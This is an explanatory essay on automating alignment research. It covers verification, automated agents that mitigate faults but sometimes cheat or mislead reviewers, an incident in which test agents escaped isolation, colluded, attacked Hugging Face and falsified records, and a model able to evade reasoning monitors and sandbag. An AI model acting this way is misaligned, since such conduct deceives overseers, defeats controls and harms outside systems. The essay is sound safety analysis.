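The main reply is that checking work is often easier than producing it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm within a minute that 89 times 97 equals 8,633. If alignment research were like this, people could safely use AI researchers far more capable than themselves.

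### What people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a safety counterpart to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the work of making AI safe. He expects disaster if self-improvement takes off while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human researchers, unless little of that work is needed or people hold back AI development.

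He therefore wants an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" that software companies start with. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP, and would then have many fast researchers for the rest of the work. If they could not succeed alone, the MVP might still help them succeed. People could use it without handing over the research, because they could keep supervising it.

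People can judge research by examining the result or the process that produced it. Someone reading a physics textbook can follow the derivations or rely on peer review and the authors' reputation. Most people do some of both. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from a superintelligent suspect, who could invent it. Similarly, a reviewer usually has good reason to think a human colleague is trying to get things right, but has much less evidence of this for an AI system.

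How well people can check results depends on the field. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate, and anyone can see whether it succeeded. Biology and physics rarely have a single number to improve, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. In philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, people can do little except think hard, and they have often failed to agree. Much alignment research resembles biology or physics, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. The AI systems doing that research could then develop better ways to check the alignment work that is closer to philosophy.

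He discusses several such ways, including breaking a hard question into easier parts and having two AI systems argue about it in front of a human judge. He doubts that these methods would let a crowd of untrained online workers judge new work in string theory, though judging research at the level of top human experts should be easier than judging a superintelligence's. People can also test whether good work carries over to harder problems. If they can check physics problems at levels one and two but not three, they can train a system on level one and see how it does on level two. This gives some evidence about level three, unless the system is scheming by behaving well where people can check its work so that they trust it where they can't.

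### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that checking could fail even if no AI system tried to deceive anyone. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI systems helps estimate how likely the next is to be scheming. Measuring this directly would mean giving the new system a chance to cause serious harm, so researchers have to test its honesty, study weaker models and look for signs inside the network, and then judge what the results imply. Experts can all make the same mistake in such a judgement.

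Nineteenth-century physicists shared the mistaken belief that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but it did little harm before an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 corrected it. A company that wrongly concludes that its new AI system is safe, however, may discover the error only after deploying it.

Human researchers have the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals what the test is about to the model being tested. An AI-designed solution might rest on concepts that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which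 Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of attempts. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as the tasks get harder to verify.

Sound studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its new system is scheming. AI researchers then produce ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how such systems behave, and the papers are worthless if that theory is false. If there is still a one in ten chance that it is false after the papers are in, the chance of scheming is about 5 per cent, roughly fifty times as high, even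 if every experiment was done correctly. AI researchers that share the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI systems condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people can examine closely. This would make the research easier to check, though someone would still have to judge whether the experiments captured what mattered.

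### Research with and without a score

The best evidence in favour of AI help comes from tasks whose results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and testing ways to train a small model, and sharing their results. To score well, a method had to improve the model's results on several tests at once without clearly damaging its mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

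The agents reduced all ten faults. In each case their best method also improved results on a test they had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

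The comparison gives the agents an advantage, however, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest and suggest dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for promising methods and people refining what the agents find.

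Another experiment comes closer to the plan of using each AI system to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little work, but the audit covered only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among its attempts.

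Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a method the researchers reported. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. The agents, the reviewer and the judge that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. They probably share any blind spots, so the true number may be higher.

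The agents could also work on a fault only if somebody had already built a test for it. A more capable system may develop faults that nobody has seen before. Other faults may appear only after days of continuous work, which makes each trial slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

The same model did much worse without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and computing power for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the human researchers rejected both of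 the agents' papers, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents started in directions much like the human authors' own. They then tested their ideas on small datasets, some artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours they had given up their most ambitious aims, and they finished with more than half of the money for model access unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues used it to repeat one of the projects.

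Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had argued publicly that AI is a normal technology, so the result favors their position. Still, the grades were low enough that a modest bias would not have changed the verdict.

The study also supports the claim that checking is easier than producing. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. These visible failures are less dangerous than the persuasive errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear. But alignment requires both searching for ways to improve a measure and deciding what is worth measuring, and the failures suggest that in mid-2026,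 AI systems were much better at the first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents trying to get a high score can also do harm, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026. It was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, and the models had fewer safeguards than the ones it provides to customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems.

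Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, spent six days investigating at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

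Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, not out of hostility to people. But OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

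Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, and joined in anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. A system that recognizes an action is wrong may therefore still take it under pressure from its peers.

The agents' cooperation also casts doubt on plans in which copies of a model check one another. These agents had separate tasks and no instruction to work together, yet some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the investigators found that agents had deliberately falsified part of the record of their actions. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. Summarizing the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,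 reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since their target was the scorer. But an agent that can falsify records to fool a scorer might also be able to fool a person who relies on those records.

The investigation relied partly on a model that had taken part in the attack. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the attack's activity, analyse them. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them, but they say they could not have done the work in the available time without it. Their finding that agents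 rarely tried to deceive people therefore probably depends in part on analysis by a model that was involved.

People and procedures failed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and forbidden internet access. The company also did not run its system for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. It also found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in such tests.

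These figures are encouraging because they suggest ordinary safeguards would have helped a great deal. But OpenAI tested its monitor on an incident it already understood, and it expects that future incidents may look different. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, feared it might be the last one people get.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

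OpenAI's monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the text that the model writes while working towards an answer. This is one of the best ways to judge the process behind a result, but it became less reliable between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, says that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

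OpenAI also rates Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The company adds that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less visible misbehaviour. If an older model misbehaves 20 times and a monitor catches 19 cases, one goes undetected. If a newer model misbehaves 12 times and the monitor catches 9, three go undetected, even though the number of flags has fallen by more than half. OpenAI's other tests make a real improvement the more likely explanation for Astra's fewer flags, but the example shows why people also need checks that do not rely on what a model writes, as OpenAI itself concludes.

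Astra's "looped" architecture caused further concern. It passes data through the same part of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the method until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

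AI systems that can deliberately underperform are a particular problem for automated alignment research. Anthropic researchers argued in 2025 that developers should address sabotage and hidden abilities soon, because the first systems capable of both would also take on alignment projects that safety depends on. If a system withheld its best ideas, reviewers could judge every paper it wrote correctly and still not notice, because it would look like a system that never had those ideas.

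### Who would be crossing "with us"?

For AI to offer to cross the singularity with humanity, there must be a party that can make the offer and keep it. The agents in the July attack did write about a "swarm" and a "collective", and the records give better evidence than the posts on Moltbook do that no human told them to. But their "we" referred to agents that were trying to pass a test, and it lasted only days. They also got in one another's way and ignored one another's requests to pause. Even agents running on the same model made opposite choices about whether to join. None of this resembles a common AI position towards humanity.

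How a model behaves towards people also depends on its training. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it to behave as they want. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining on text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on different amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

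Stories like Urban's tale of Turry may therefore make real systems slightly more like the machines they describe. The size of the effect is unclear, because the researchers wrote documents for the purpose and chose how much to train the models on them, and leading models are far larger and receive much more training afterwards. The effect may also be minor compared with other causes. OpenAI traced the July attack to causes including agents' persistence with impossible tasks and training that had rewarded cheating, and did not mention fiction.

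Warnings about hostile AI are still worth publishing because people need them. Developers choose their models' training data, and the experiment suggests that adding examples of AI systems behaving well would be a better remedy than withholding the warnings.

If extra documents can change a model's behaviour as much as they did in this experiment, an AI's declaration of goodwill is mainly evidence of its training. The goodwill may still be real in the sense that the model reliably acts on it, but only its behaviour can show that. A model also cannot guarantee that it will keep a promise, because its developer can retrain it, change its instructions or replace it.

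For now, only the companies can make such a promise, and outsiders need access to check whether they keep it. OpenAI gave the investigators a great deal, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But it also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.
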